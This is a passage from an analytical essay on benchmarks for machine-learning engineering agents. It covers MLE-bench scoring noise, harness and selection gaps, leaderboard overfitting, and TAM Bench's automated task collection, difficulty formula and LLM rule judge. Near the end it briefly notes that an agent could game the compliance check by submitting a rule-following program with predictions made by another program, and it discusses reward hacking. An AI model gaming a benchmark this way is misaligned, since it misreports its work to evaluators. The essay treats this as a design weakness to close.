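| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 (1.00) | 1 (0.93) | 3 (0.03) |
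| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 (0.63) | 2 (0.88) | 3 (0.58) |
| SWE-fficiency (seven models only) | 36.3% | 4 (0.10) | 5 (0.01) | 4 (0.02) |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 (0.10) | 3 (0.52) | 3 (0.73) |

Graded credit helps most in separating agents on ALE-Bench, but it makes the top agents on MLE-bench harder to tell apart. Only 10.8% of MLE-bench runs beat the gold threshold, so pass/fail scoring loses little information about how far runs exceed it. Dong and colleagues attribute the extra noise from graded credit to the heavy tail of Kaggle metrics, where a few competitions produce extreme scores.

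Such scores could come from competitions where gold is far from a perfect score, judging by the medal thresholds that Tam and colleagues collected. In one competition on tabular data, gold starts at an AUC of 0.998, so a perfect model could beat it by only 0.002. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, a do-nothing submission has a log loss of 1.096 and gold starts at 0.984, only a tenth of the way to a perfect score of 0. An agent with a newer language model might beat gold there by several times the gap between gold and the median.

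A few such results can cancel a more consistent agent's lead. Suppose agent A scores 1 on six of ten competitions and 0 on the rest, while agent B scores 1 on three, 3 on one and 0 on the other six. A leads six to four in gold medals, but both agents have 6 points of graded credit.

The any-medal rate may become less useful for comparing agents as they improve. At the top of the leaderboard, the gold rate can already show differences that the any-medal rate hides. *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* compares Iris with AIBuildAI, another agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. Their any-medal rates are only 1.8 points apart, at 64.9% and 63.1%, but their gold rates are 39.1% and 25.8%, a difference of ten competitions. Gold was rarer in Dong and colleagues' data, where 10.8% of runs beat the gold threshold.

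Agents can pass the same task with very different results. Dong and colleagues reran four models on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and recorded quantities that the original tests measure but do not report. Three of the models tied on the number of passes. On one task, all three passed every time, but one typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two made it only 1.3 times as fast. With three attempts per task, this is good evidence that the models differ on that task, but weaker evidence about which is better overall.

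### What a gap between two agents measures

Even a gap too large to be chance may not show which part of an agent is responsible. Leaderboard entries used different backbone models, ran for 12 to 36 hours, and had hardware ranging from one older V100 GPU to two much faster H100s. AIDE and R&D-Agent are one of the few pairs tested with the same model and time limit, and they scored 17.1% and 22.4% with o1-preview. Most of the rise to 61.3% came with both newer backbone models and newer harnesses.

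The matched experiments of Brilliantov and colleagues avoid this problem, but the size and even the direction of the gap between the plain session and the elaborate harnesses depend on the model:

| Backbone model | Plain session | Best elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 47.1% (AiScientist) |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% (Arbor) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% (Arbor) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | 22.2% (MLEvolve) |

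Their confidence intervals also cover only the variation between seeds, with the 30 tasks held fixed. The GLM 5.2 result still holds in a test that accounts for the choice of tasks. The plain session had a higher medal rate than AiScientist on 12 tasks, a lower rate on 1 and the same rate on 17. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1 would occur about 0.3% of the time.

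A smaller gap fails this test. With Kimi K3, the plain session beat MLEvolve by 10 points, and the published interval for that lead (3.3 to 16.7 points) excludes zero. But the plain session was ahead on seven tasks and behind on two, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 18% of the time. The plain session probably does win more medals on these 30 tasks, though it is much less certain that it would on another 30.

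The choice of harness can still matter, even though Brilliantov and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding elaborate machinery to a strong model. With GLM 5.2, medal rates ranged from 62.5% for the plain session to 24.4% for ScienceFlow, so a poor match between model and harness can greatly reduce the medal rate.

ScienceFlow's results also show that a headline score may reveal little about a harness. Its developers reported 70.2%, the highest of the August 2026 results above, but it came last of five in the matched test. That test used a different model and different hardware, and only five of its 30 tasks came from the easier Lite set. Brilliantov and colleagues fixed a fault that stopped ScienceFlow from working with GLM 5.2, and found no clear improvement from changing its number of parallel workers. They may still have missed settings that ScienceFlow's developers would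 have used.

A ten-point gap on a leaderboard could come from small differences in settings that developers would hardly think to report. MLEvolve won no medals on ten tasks when DeepSeek V4 Flash used its maximum reasoning effort, but had a medal rate of 25% at medium effort. The longer reasoning took so much time that MLEvolve tried an average of 18.5 candidate programs per run instead of 62.8. In another experiment, Brilliantov and colleagues sent the plain agent four short messages during the day with the time elapsed, and its medal rate fell from 59.4% to 48.9%.

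Other work supports a larger role for the harness, at least outside the conditions of that study. *MLExpert* tested a small model, Nex-N2.5-mini, on MLE-bench Lite. The model's any-medal rate was 47.0% in the paper's own harness and 36.4% in Claude Code, a general coding tool, which fits the pattern of smaller models needing more help. *MLE Agents* (Raj, 2026) describes agents that improve the models behind a large search service, where each experiment takes hours and engineers set the direction. Raj concludes that the design of the loop around the model was "just as critical" as the model. This conclusion is based on experience rather than a matched comparison, but the work also differs from a one-day competition.

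### The selection gap

Part of the difference between two agents can come from how well they choose among their own submissions. With Kimi K3, Brilliantov and colleagues measured these any-medal rates for the submission each agent chose and for its best one by hidden test score:

| Harness | Agent's own choice | Best submission | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain session | 60.0% | 65.6% | 5.6 points |
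| Arbor | 60.0% | 61.1% | 1.1 points |
| AiScientist | 52.2% | 53.3% | 1.1 points |
| MLEvolve | 50.0% | 63.3% | 13.3 points |

MLEvolve's best submissions were almost as good as the plain session's and better than Arbor's. It came last because it often chose the wrong submission. Someone reading only the final scores might conclude that it builds worse models, and try to improve its model building instead of how it chooses a submission.

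Choosing submissions by validation score favours lucky ones, especially when each program uses its own validation data, because a high score may then come from an easier set of examples.

Brilliantov and colleagues tried to reduce the gap for an agent that made repeated independent attempts over 12 hours. The original gap was 5.4 percentile points. Stricter instructions about validation reduced it to 3.8. Starting every attempt from a shared baseline program with a common validation procedure reduced it to 2.0, but the best submissions also became worse, with their average percentile falling from 68.0 to 63.3. The submissions the agent actually chose scored 61.2, slightly below the original 62.6. A small selection gap is therefore not a sign of a good agent by itself. An agent that makes only one submission has no gap at all. (The confidence intervals for the chosen submissions overlap, so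 none of these methods is a proven improvement.)

### Overfitting to the leaderboard

Researchers studied the same problem in human competitions long before agents entered them. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in *The Ladder* how an entrant could climb a public leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Suppose the task is to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The entrant submits 100 sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote on each question. Each remaining set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined answers would score about 57% on the public leaderboard but only 50% on new questions.

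Under a proposed remedy called the Ladder, the leaderboard reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Entrants then learn nothing they can exploit from most random changes to a submission.

In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private leaderboard scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Human entrants mostly submit serious attempts at the task, and they can submit only a limited number of times a day. An automated agent that receives test scores can make far more attempts and search directly for whatever raises the score, so this result may not apply to it.

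MLE-bench prevents this within a run by hiding the test score from the agent. It cannot prevent developers from grading many versions of a harness on the same 75 competitions and publishing the best. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1.3 points, the highest score will exceed their true rate by about two points on average, or one and a half competitions. The seven development competitions are meant to avoid this, but each is worth 14 points, so their scores are too noisy to guide small improvements.

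## Collecting tasks with a web agent

MLE-bench uses competitions that were all chosen and prepared by hand, so adding new ones takes a lot of work. TAM Bench, released in September 2025, was designed to automate this work. A web agent gathers competition pages and leaderboards, GPT-4o converts each page into a standard record, and four filters remove unsuitable competitions. Jia and colleagues call this a "fully automated benchmark construction method". Their paper supports this claim for gathering and summarising web pages, but much less for turning a competition into a working test.

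### How the agent reads a competition site

The agent visits the competition sites Kaggle, AIcrowd and Biendata. Jia and colleagues built it on Browser-Use, an open-source framework that lets a language model operate a browser through natural-language commands.

The software has four layers that work in a loop. Suppose the agent has opened the front page of the speech recognition competition and has to find what data the competition provides. The page-structure layer converts the web page into text that a language model can read. The model in the agent layer then picks the next action, which is to open the "Data" tab. The controller layer translates this action into a browser command, and the browser layer runs the command in a real browser. The page-structure layer then converts the new page, and the model picks another action.

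Jia and colleagues gave the controller an extra tool that removes advertisements and menus from web pages and saves the rest as lightly formatted text. The agent uses it to collect each competition's overview, data description and evaluation rules. The agent also collects the private leaderboard, which TAM Bench uses to rank agents against human entrants and to rate each task's difficulty.

An ordinary scraping program relies on the layout of one site and has to be rewritten for the next. A browser agent can work on a new site without site-specific code, which is most useful when the site has no download API. Kaggle has one, and MLE-bench uses it.

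But reading web pages was probably a small part of building MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues also scraped their task descriptions from Kaggle's pages, and a web agent does not help with dividing the data or writing the grading programs.

### A standard record for each task

GPT-4o turns each saved page into a schema, a list of fields that is the same for every competition. The record for the speech competition looks like this, slightly shortened:

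| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task type | classification |
| Goal | predict the correct label for simple spoken commands |
| Metric | multiclass accuracy (formula left blank) |
| Target column | label |
| Training data | an archive of one-second clips, in folders named after their labels |
| Test data | an archive of more than 150,000 clips |
| Inference data | blank |
| Output format | a table of file names and labels |
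| Special instructions | use "unknown" for any other command; use the background noise to make extra silence samples if needed; "must-use features" |

A blank field shows that information is missing. The missing formula matters little here because accuracy is easy to calculate. For an unusual metric, whoever writes the grading program would have to go back to the original page.

Wrong entries are harder to spot. The last special instruction begins with "Must-use features" and continues with "Consider extracting acoustic features", so it is unclear whether it is a rule or a suggestion. TAM Bench uses the special instructions field to check whether agents obey a task's rules, and a judge model marked one agent's program as breaking this instruction. The instruction about background noise is also optional, and only the one about the "unknown" label is clearly a rule.

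The entry for the test data describes Kaggle's original files. Jia and colleagues rebuild test sets from the public training data, which has only 64,727 clips for this competition, so a rebuilt test set cannot contain 150,000 clips. MLE-bench warns agents that the files may differ from the description, but the TAM Bench paper mentions no such warning.

Jia and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o fills in a field wrongly, and even a low error rate could affect many tasks. Suppose each of the nine fields is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent. The chance that a record has no errors is then

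0.99⁹ ≈ 91%,

so about 13 of TAM Bench's 150 tasks would have at least one. A rough estimate of the real rate would be cheap. If someone compared 30 randomly chosen records with the original pages and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the records were faulty.

### Filling the gaps in MLE-bench

GPT-4o also labelled all of MLE-bench's competitions by subject and type of data. Jia and colleagues used the labels to find neglected areas, including e-commerce, bioinformatics and graph data, which describe networks of linked items such as papers that cite one another. They kept MLE-bench's 75 competitions and added 75 more:

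| Type of data | Tasks added | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular | 26 | predicting which borrowers will default |
| Text | 19 | finding the misconception behind a wrong answer in mathematics |
| Graph | 9 | predicting how long AI models take to run |
| Multimodal (several types together) | 8 | estimating plant traits from photographs and other data |
| Audio | 7 | identifying birds by their calls |
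| Image | 6 | detecting abdominal injuries in scans |

The additions make the collection more varied. By TAM Bench's labels, more than half of MLE-bench's competitions use images and none use graphs. About 30% of the tasks in the combined set use images. Still, nearly four fifths of the 150 tasks are tabular, text or image problems, and only 6% use graphs.

Some tasks may have been added because they were easy to collect. At least eleven of the 26 new tabular tasks come from Kaggle's Playground Series of practice competitions. Scores on those competitions' leaderboards may be too close together for rankings to mean much, as they are in two of MLE-bench's practice competitions.

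Some of the gaps were also smaller than Jia and colleagues suggest. They say that existing benchmarks lack e-commerce recommendation and educational analytics, but MLE-bench already had the H&M fashion competition and one on scoring student essays. Adding more tasks is still worthwhile because one task per subject is thin coverage.

The data-type labels are partly a matter of judgement. MLE-bench classifies the pizza competition as text and a competition on transparent conductors as tabular, while TAM Bench labels both multimodal. Either label is defensible for the pizza requests, which come with data about the person asking. But TAM Bench has only twelve multimodal tasks, so a few labelling decisions can change how well it seems to cover that category. These decisions also affect agents' scores, because TAM Bench gives more weight to tasks from rarer data types.

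### Sets of 18, 54 and 150 tasks

TAM Bench comes in three sizes. The Lite set has 18 tasks, with one easy, one medium and one hard task for each of the six data types. The Medium set has 54, with three at each difficulty level for each type. The Full set has all 150 and is not balanced by difficulty and data type.

Jia and colleagues allowed eight hours per task on one A10 GPU, so a single pass through the Lite set takes at most 144 GPU-hours, compared with 528 for MLE-bench Lite at its standard time limit. But the Lite set has only one task for each combination of data type and difficulty. A result for "hard audio", for example, comes from a single bird-call competition and may reflect that competition's peculiarities.

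Jia and colleagues tested agents only on the Lite set, so they have not shown that agents can realistically attempt the other 132 tasks under the same conditions. Some of these tasks could be very demanding. Three come from *OGB-LSC* (2021), a challenge on very large graph datasets, some with billions of links, while the machine used in the TAM Bench experiments had 60 GB of memory.

### The filters and what got past them

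Jia and colleagues describe four filters for candidate tasks:

- Exclude competitions from before 2023, which models are more likely to have seen in training.
- Exclude those without a public dataset.
- Exclude those without correct test answers or a reproducible way to divide the data.
- Exclude those whose official scoring cannot be reproduced.

At least six of the 75 added tasks break the date rule. One of them, the Cornell bird-call competition, is in the Lite set. The contest appears in Google's *A competition to identify bird calls using machine learning*, and a timeline on WILDLABS, a conservation technology site, gives its entry deadline as September 8, 2020. The three OGB-LSC tasks were part of the 2021 KDD Cup. The names of two other audio tasks, "BirdCLEF 2021" and "ml2021spring-hw2", suggest that they also date from 2021.

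Two more tasks, Lux AI Season 3 and the Efficient Chess AI Challenge, seem incompatible with the rules on test answers and scoring. In both, entrants submit programs that play against one another, so there is no file of correct answers. NeurIPS, the conference that featured Lux AI Season 3, describes a leaderboard based on the results of its games. According to FIDE, the international chess federation, each chess bot plays others with a similar rating, and its rating rises when it wins and falls when it loses. TAM Bench scores a table of predictions against a table of test labels, which does not fit a game-playing program. The maintainers could have the program play a fixed group of saved opponents, but the paper does not describe this.

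The filters may have failed, or Jia and colleagues may have made deliberate exceptions. They do not report how many competitions the agent collected or how many each filter removed, so readers cannot tell how well the filters work.

TAM Bench's filters also omit two of MLE-bench's criteria. They do not require a licence that permits the data's use in a benchmark, which a freely downloadable dataset may lack. They also do not require the original training and test data to come from the same distribution.

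### Rebuilding and checking the test sets

Jia and colleagues rebuilt the test sets instead of sending agents' predictions to Kaggle for late grading, because Kaggle limits daily submissions.

Jia and colleagues checked the rebuilt test sets by scoring sample submissions both on Kaggle and in their own system, and found the scores nearly identical. MLE-bench uses the same weak check. They had already uploaded one file per competition, so they could have also uploaded a trained model's predictions without exceeding the daily limits.

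They describe this check only for Kaggle. A similar check may be possible for some tasks from other sites. For example, AIcrowd's *LifeCLEF 2020 Bird* reopened its official evaluation to submissions after the deadline.

One result from the speech competition suggests a fault that the check did not catch. An agent using GPT-4.1 scored 0.7% accuracy, while random guessing among the twelve labels would score about 8%. A trained classifier should not do that much worse than chance, so the hidden answers may not match the task description, or the submission may have paired labels with the wrong files. In MLE-bench's version of this competition, the test set has too many kinds of label, which Chan and colleagues list as a known fault. If TAM Bench's version has the same fault, it would explain part of the low score.

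### What still needs people

Jia and colleagues clearly describe automatic methods for some steps, while others probably needed human work:

| Step | Method in the paper | Likely human work |
|---|---|---|
| Collect pages and leaderboards | web agent | creating accounts and accepting site rules |
| Write the standard record | GPT-4o | checking it against the original page |
| Label subjects and data types | GPT-4o | deciding which gaps to fill |
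| Apply the filters | four stated rules | settling doubtful cases and checking licences |
| Rebuild the test set | new split of the training data | choosing a split that suits the data and removing leaks |
| Grade submissions | custom program | writing and testing the program |

AIcrowd requires entrants to accept a competition's rules before submitting results, and the Cornell competition on Kaggle had a similar requirement. A browser agent could click the button to accept, but the account holder makes the agreement and should know its terms.

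Checking whether a task can be run takes more work, and many candidates can fail at this stage. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to improve on published research code, used automatic rules to find about 380 candidates with a recent publication date, public files and a clear metric. People then tried to install each project's software and locate its data within 15 to 20 minutes. Only 48 projects, or 13%, made it into the benchmark.

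Checking 380 projects for that long would take roughly 95 to 127 hours. TAM Bench would probably lose fewer tasks, because research code is often harder to run than a Kaggle competition and the strict time limit may have excluded some usable projects. Even so, passing automatic filters does not guarantee that a task works.

Jia and colleagues say their method greatly reduces repetitive labour, but they do not report how many hours they spent on TAM Bench or compare that with building the same tasks by hand. A fair comparison would include the time spent correcting records, repairing data splits and testing grading programs. If those steps take most of the time, automating the web browsing would save little.

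### Does TAM Bench resist contamination?

The date filter applies only to added tasks, not to the half of the Full set that comes from MLE-bench. *AutoMind* (2025), a paper on a data science agent, notes that most MLE-bench tasks date from before 2023, and several from 2018 or earlier.

Ten of the 18 tasks in TAM Bench's Lite set and 20 of the 54 in its Medium set come from MLE-bench. Nine of those ten Lite tasks are competitions that ended before 2023. Together with the Cornell bird-call competition, they put more than half of the Lite set before TAM Bench's own cut-off.

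OGB-LSC poses a further problem because it is a public research benchmark, and researchers have reason to publish methods and code for it.

Even if Jia and colleagues had applied the date filter to every task, it would have become less effective over time. A competition from 2024 may be new to a model trained on data up to 2023, but a model trained in 2026 could have seen its winning solutions in training. The answers to some tasks also appear in news reports. TAM Bench includes two competitions, from 2024 and 2025, to predict the results of American college basketball tournaments, and a later model's training data could include those results.

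A better rule would be to compare each competition's end date with the tested model's training cutoff and report separate scores for competitions that ended before and after it. A much lower score on the later competitions would be a warning sign, though those tasks might just be harder. Jia and colleagues do not report this comparison, and with only 18 tasks it would be very noisy.

*AutoMind* takes a simpler approach, testing agents on 15 MLE-bench tasks and two from recent AI competitions. Two tasks are too few to measure contamination, but researchers can add some newer problems this way without building a new benchmark.

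### Fixed until someone reruns it

TAM Bench's method can add new tasks, but its published list of 150 is as fixed as MLE-bench's list of 75. The list cannot include competitions announced after the paper came out in September 2025. Jia and colleagues wrote that they were expanding the Full set but gave no schedule for rerunning the web agent and no system for numbering versions.

Rerunning the web agent could quickly produce records for hundreds of new competitions. Each competition would still need a sound data split and a tested grading program before it could be used to score an agent, so the speed of that work will determine how often TAM Bench can be renewed.

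## Automatic difficulty ratings and scores with several parts

"Metric Optimization", at the end of the TAM Bench paper's full title, refers to Jia and colleagues' redesign of the score. They replaced MLE-bench's hand-made difficulty ratings with a formula. Instead of a single medal rate, they report two checks on the submission file, a check on whether the agent's code obeys the task's rules, and a leaderboard rank that gives extra weight to rarer types of data.

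### The difficulty formula

MLE-bench rates difficulty by engineers' estimates of working time, which Jia and colleagues criticize as subjective, expensive and hard to scale up. Their formula calculates difficulty using only the human leaderboard's mean score, best score and number of participants.

The first step puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

NormMean = (mean − min) / (max − min),

NormBest = (best − min) / (max − min).

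For a metric with natural limits, such as AUC, the minimum and maximum are those limits. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If higher scores are better, the rating is

difficulty = 0.4 × (1 − NormMean) + 0.1 × log₁₀(participants + 1) + 0.5 × (1 − NormBest).

If lower scores are better, the difficulty formula uses NormMean and NormBest instead of 1 − NormMean and 1 − NormBest. A task is easy if its difficulty score is at most 0.6, medium if it is above 0.6 and up to 0.85, and hard if it is above 0.85.

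Suppose 1,500 people entered a competition scored by AUC, with a mean of 0.80 and a best score of 0.95. The rating is

0.4 × 0.20 + 0.1 × log₁₀(1,501) + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.080 + 0.318 + 0.025 ≈ 0.42,

which makes the task easy. Three quarters of the total comes from the number of participants.

Jia and colleagues include the number of entrants because a task's popularity or accessibility may affect the best score anyone achieves. A tenfold increase in entrants adds about 0.1 to the rating. But the number of entrants is an unreliable sign of difficulty, since competitions for beginners can also attract many people. A hard problem on a little-known site also gets a lower rating than the same problem on Kaggle.

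The formula can also underestimate the difficulty of a very hard AUC task. If nobody in the example had done better than guessing, the mean and best scores would both be about 0.5 and the rating would be 0.77, which is only medium. Such a competition would need about 10,000 participants to be rated hard.

### When the leaderboard sets the range

Many metrics have no upper limit, including the root mean squared error used for taxi fares. For these, Jia and colleagues take the minimum and maximum from the private leaderboard. The best score is then always one end of the range. With an error metric, the best score is the minimum, so NormBest is 0. With an unbounded metric where higher is better, the best score is the maximum, so 1 − NormBest is 0. Either way, the term with the largest weight vanishes. For an error metric, this leaves

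difficulty = 0.4 × NormMean + 0.1 × log₁₀(participants + 1).

NormMean cannot exceed 1, so the first term is at most 0.4. A hard rating therefore needs more than 0.45 from the second term, which requires more than 10^4.5, or about 31,600, participants. That many would be enough only if almost everyone did as badly as the worst entrant. If the mean score were halfway between the best and worst, a hard rating would require more than three million participants.

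A single bad entry can also change the rating. Suppose 1,000 teams have errors between 3 and 10, with a mean of 4, so that NormMean is 1/7. Another team then uploads a broken file with an error of 10,000. The mean rises to about 14, but the range grows much more, so NormMean falls to 0.001 and the task looks slightly easier.

The competition that Kaggle calls stanford-covid-vaccine is a useful check on the formula, because TAM Bench lists it as hard. Entrants had to predict how quickly different parts of RNA molecules break down, which could help with designing more stable vaccines. The metric averages the root mean squared error over three kinds of measurement, so it has no upper limit. According to Wayment-Steele, Kladwang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for predicting RNA degradation via dual crowdsourcing*, 1,636 teams took part. The highest rating the formula could give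 is

0.4 + 0.1 × log₁₀(1,637) ≈ 0.72,

which is medium. Counting people instead of teams does not rescue the label. With ten people in every team, the limit would be 0.82.

Jia and colleagues may have calculated the label with a different range from the one they describe. If they used 0, a perfect score, as the minimum, the best-score term would still affect the rating. Given the winner's actual error of 0.342, a hypothetical mean of 0.40 and a worst score of 0.50 would produce a rating of 0.98, well within the hard range. With the same mean and a worst score of 1.00, the rating would be 0.65, or medium, so the label would still depend on the worst entrant's score.

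TAM Bench's 18-task Lite set uses the competition as its only hard tabular task, but the competition is not hard by the published formula, which leaves the set without one.

Other labels in the Full set are surprising. The first AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize is labeled easy, while one of the practice competitions in Kaggle's Playground Series is labeled hard. The vanishing term could explain the Olympiad's label. In a contest scored by the number of problems solved, with the range taken from the leaderboard, the term would be zero whether the winner solved every problem or half of them.

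### Agreement with MLE-bench's ratings

Jia and colleagues tested the formula by comparing its labels with the complexity ratings assigned by MLE-bench's engineers. The labels matched for 51 of the 75 competitions. The formula moved one of the other 24 from easy to hard and the rest to a neighbouring level.

An agreement of 68% is less impressive than it sounds. Calling every competition medium would match MLE-bench on 38 of the 75 and would never be more than one level off. If labels were assigned at random in MLE-bench's own proportions, they would match about 38% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, would then be

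(0.68 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.48.

This agreement is moderate, and some of it may come from the choice of weights. Jia and colleagues say that they set the weights "empirically" but not how. If they adjusted them while looking at MLE-bench's labels, the comparison is not an independent test.

MLE-bench's labels are an imperfect standard, since o1-preview won slightly more medals at high complexity than at medium. The labels estimate an engineer's working time, while the formula summarises the scores of past entrants. Chan and colleagues rated each competition for an engineer working today and expect that the ratings may need updating. The formula's rating of a 2013 competition reflects what people found hard in 2013 and will stay the same however much the tools improve.

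*Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), a collection of six datasets that include mathematics problems and chess puzzles, estimates difficulty from who succeeded and who failed. One of its methods is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, each solver has an ability *θ*, each problem has a difficulty *b*, and the probability of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

A solver whose ability equals the problem's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one point higher succeeds 73% of the time. Fitting the model to real attempts gives a high difficulty to problems that strong solvers fail, and the metric's scale does not affect the result. The second method, Glicko-2, is related to Elo ratings.

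These methods need many solvers to attempt the same problems. MLE-bench now has enough agents to make a trial worthwhile, since Dong and colleagues were able to analyse 27 of them on 74 of its competitions. The ratings would measure difficulty for agents, which is what someone comparing agents wants to know, but they would shift as new agents arrived.

### Ranks weighted by data type

TAM Bench's main performance measure is the agent's position on the human leaderboard divided by the number of participants, so lower is better. Jia and colleagues then average the ranks with weights:

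weighted rank = Σ (rank*ᵢ* / *fᵢ*) / Σ (1 / *fᵢ*),

where *fᵢ* is the number of tasks that have the same type of data as task *i*. This is the same as averaging the ranks within each data type and then averaging those averages.

On the Lite set, each of the six data types has three tasks, so every task has a weight of one third and the weighted rank equals the ordinary average. The weighting therefore had no effect on the only results Jia and colleagues published.

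It can make a large difference to an unbalanced set. Suppose an agent has a rank of 20% on each of eight image tasks and 90% on each of two audio tasks. The ordinary average is

(8 × 20% + 2 × 90%) / 10 = 34%,

while the weighted rank is

(20% + 90%) / 2 = 55%.

The first score describes the agent's typical result on these ten tasks, and the second treats images and audio as equally important, so neither is more correct. A hospital that works almost entirely with scans would learn more from the image results alone. Weighting also makes the total noisier, because two audio tasks carry half the weight in the 55% score.

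In the Full set, one graph task would count about five times as much as one image task. A task's weight also depends on how it is labeled, and calling the pizza competition multimodal instead of text roughly triples its weight. Jia and colleagues also report separate averages for each data type and difficulty level, which don't require choosing weights.

### The experiment of 2025

Jia and colleagues ran two harnesses, AIDE and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each combination attempted each of the 18 Lite tasks once. The researchers recorded how often the agent saved a file of predictions and how often that file was valid, meaning it had the same structure as the file of correct answers.

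| Harness and model | Average rank (lower is better) | Saved a file | Valid file | Constraint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, GPT-4.1 | 87% | 72% | 56% | 88.2% |
| AIDE, DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 39% | 28% | 90.4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-4.1 | 88% | 78% | 56% | 84.3% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 56% | 28% | 86.9% |

These agents are long out of date, and the conditions held at least one of them back. Jia and colleagues limited AIDE to ten steps to save money, compared with 500 in MLE-bench's standard runs, so AIDE may have stopped well before its eight hours were up. The results still help show how the measures behave.

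The average ranks are all close to last place because a task without a usable submission counts as 100%, or last. Jia and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3's average may have benefited from including only the tasks where it succeeded. Their task-by-task results rule this out, because they match the published averages only if failures count as 100%. If failures were excluded, AIDE's average would be 50% with DeepSeek-V3 and 78% with GPT-4.1.

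AIDE with DeepSeek-V3 has the best average only because it came first in the RNA competition. If it had finished 80% of the way down that leaderboard, as AIDE did with GPT-4.1, its average would have been 91%, equal to the worst of the four.

Jia and colleagues present this first place as a breakthrough. The agent's error was 0.310, compared with 0.342 for the best human team. (Their discussion credits OpenHands, but the task-by-task results show that the agent was AIDE and that OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3 produced nothing valid on this task.)

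The two errors were measured on different test sets. Wayment-Steele and colleagues explain that most of the final test data came from new RNA molecules with longer measured stretches, which the organisers chose to keep models from simply fitting the original length. TAM Bench's test set comes from the training data, which has only the shorter stretches. One notebook that many entrants copied had an error of 0.361 on the final test but 0.249 on the public leaderboard, which used the shorter molecules.

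The agent's error of 0.310 is more comparable to the 0.249, and it is worse. It does beat a simple baseline, which had an error of 0.359 on the public leaderboard. The comparison is still rough, because the organisers removed noisy measurements from the public test set and TAM Bench may not have done so. But the claim that the agent beat every human team has no good support.

The results by difficulty level are also hard to interpret. The last two columns below come from the task-by-task results for all four combinations together:

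| Difficulty | Average rank | Submissions with a rank | Average rank of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.5% | 15 of 24 | 69% |
| Medium | 91.5% | 12 of 24 | 83% |
| Hard | 92.75% | 7 of 24 | 75% |

The small rise from medium to hard comes entirely from failed submissions. Among ranked submissions, agents did better on the hard tasks, though without the RNA result the figure for hard tasks would be 88%. Seven submissions are too few to draw a conclusion. All four combinations also failed on every graph task, including the one rated easy.

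Leaderboard rank is a poor test of a difficulty rating because the human entrants faced the same problem, and a task that is equally hard for everyone need not lower an agent's rank. The proportion of valid submissions, which fell from 15 to 12 to 7, is better evidence that the tasks rated harder were harder for these agents.

### Judging code against a task's rules

A good score does not show that an agent did the work as asked. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), a survey, makes this point about data analysis agents and notes that the quality of the process is harder to measure consistently than the final answer. TAM Bench's constraint pass rate is an attempt to measure part of that quality.

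The rules come from the special instructions in each task's record, which GPT-4o wrote from the competition page. GPT-4o is also the judge. It receives one rule and the agent's final program, answers yes or no, and gives a short reason. If the program has no relevant evidence, the judge must answer no. The pass rate is the number of rules passed divided by the total.

Jia and colleagues show the judge only the final program because earlier drafts may be incomplete or overwritten. This is sensible, but they do not describe rerunning the program to confirm that it produces the submitted predictions. Without that check, an agent could submit a program that follows the rules along with predictions made by a different program.

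Their worked example is the speech recognition program that reduces each clip to sixteen numbers. The judge considered three rules:

| Rule in the record | Binding? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use "unknown" for any command outside the list | yes | pass |
| Use the background noise to make more silence samples "if needed" | no | pass |
| "Must-use features: Consider extracting" MFCCs or spectrograms | unclear | fail |

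MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients) compactly describe a sound's frequencies, spaced roughly as people hear them. A spectrogram shows how the frequencies change over time. The program instead takes ten frequency values from the first 32 milliseconds of each one-second clip, and the judge was right that this is a different and cruder method.

The record's wording is ambiguous, so it is unclear whether the program broke a rule. Elsewhere in the paper, Jia and colleagues present the rule as definite, listing "must use MFCC features" among the stringent requirements that agents often violate. But the record's description of the training data mentions raw audio as another possible input. An agent that trained a neural network on raw audio would be following one part of the record and could fail under another.

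An agent could also lose marks under the optional second rule. An agent with enough silence samples would leave the background noise alone, and the judge's instructions would then require it to answer no. The speech program's pass rate is 66.7% if suggestions count and 100% if they do not. A crude choice of features already lowers the agent's accuracy, so there is little reason to penalise it again.

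The problem here began when a model decided what the rules were; the judge made no obvious mistake. Voria et al. (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, had a similar problem when studying whether coding agents follow the instructions software projects write for them. Two language models sorted the instructions and agreed only 76.1% of the time on which to label "observable". Voria et al. warn that this error carries over into their later results.

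The four published pass rates, which range from 84.3% to 90.4%, are too close to rank the agents. If a typical task has three rules, as the speech task does, the 18 tasks have 54 rules in total, and a difference of six points is about three verdicts. Jia and colleagues report that AIDE running GPT-4.1 had the best compliance, but DeepSeek-V3 had a higher pass rate than GPT-4.1 in both harnesses.

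They also report no comparison between the judge's verdicts and those of human reviewers. Because the judge must answer no when in doubt, it probably fails some programs that obey the rules. If it marked one in ten obeyed rules as broken and caught every rule that was actually broken, a true pass rate of 98% would appear as 88%.

The pass rate also doesn't prevent reward hacking, although Jia and colleagues say it helps to. They report it in a separate column, so a program that breaks every rule keeps its place on the leaderboard. To remove the incentive to cheat, the benchmark would have to reject the submission, as NatureBench does when its judge finds a shortcut.

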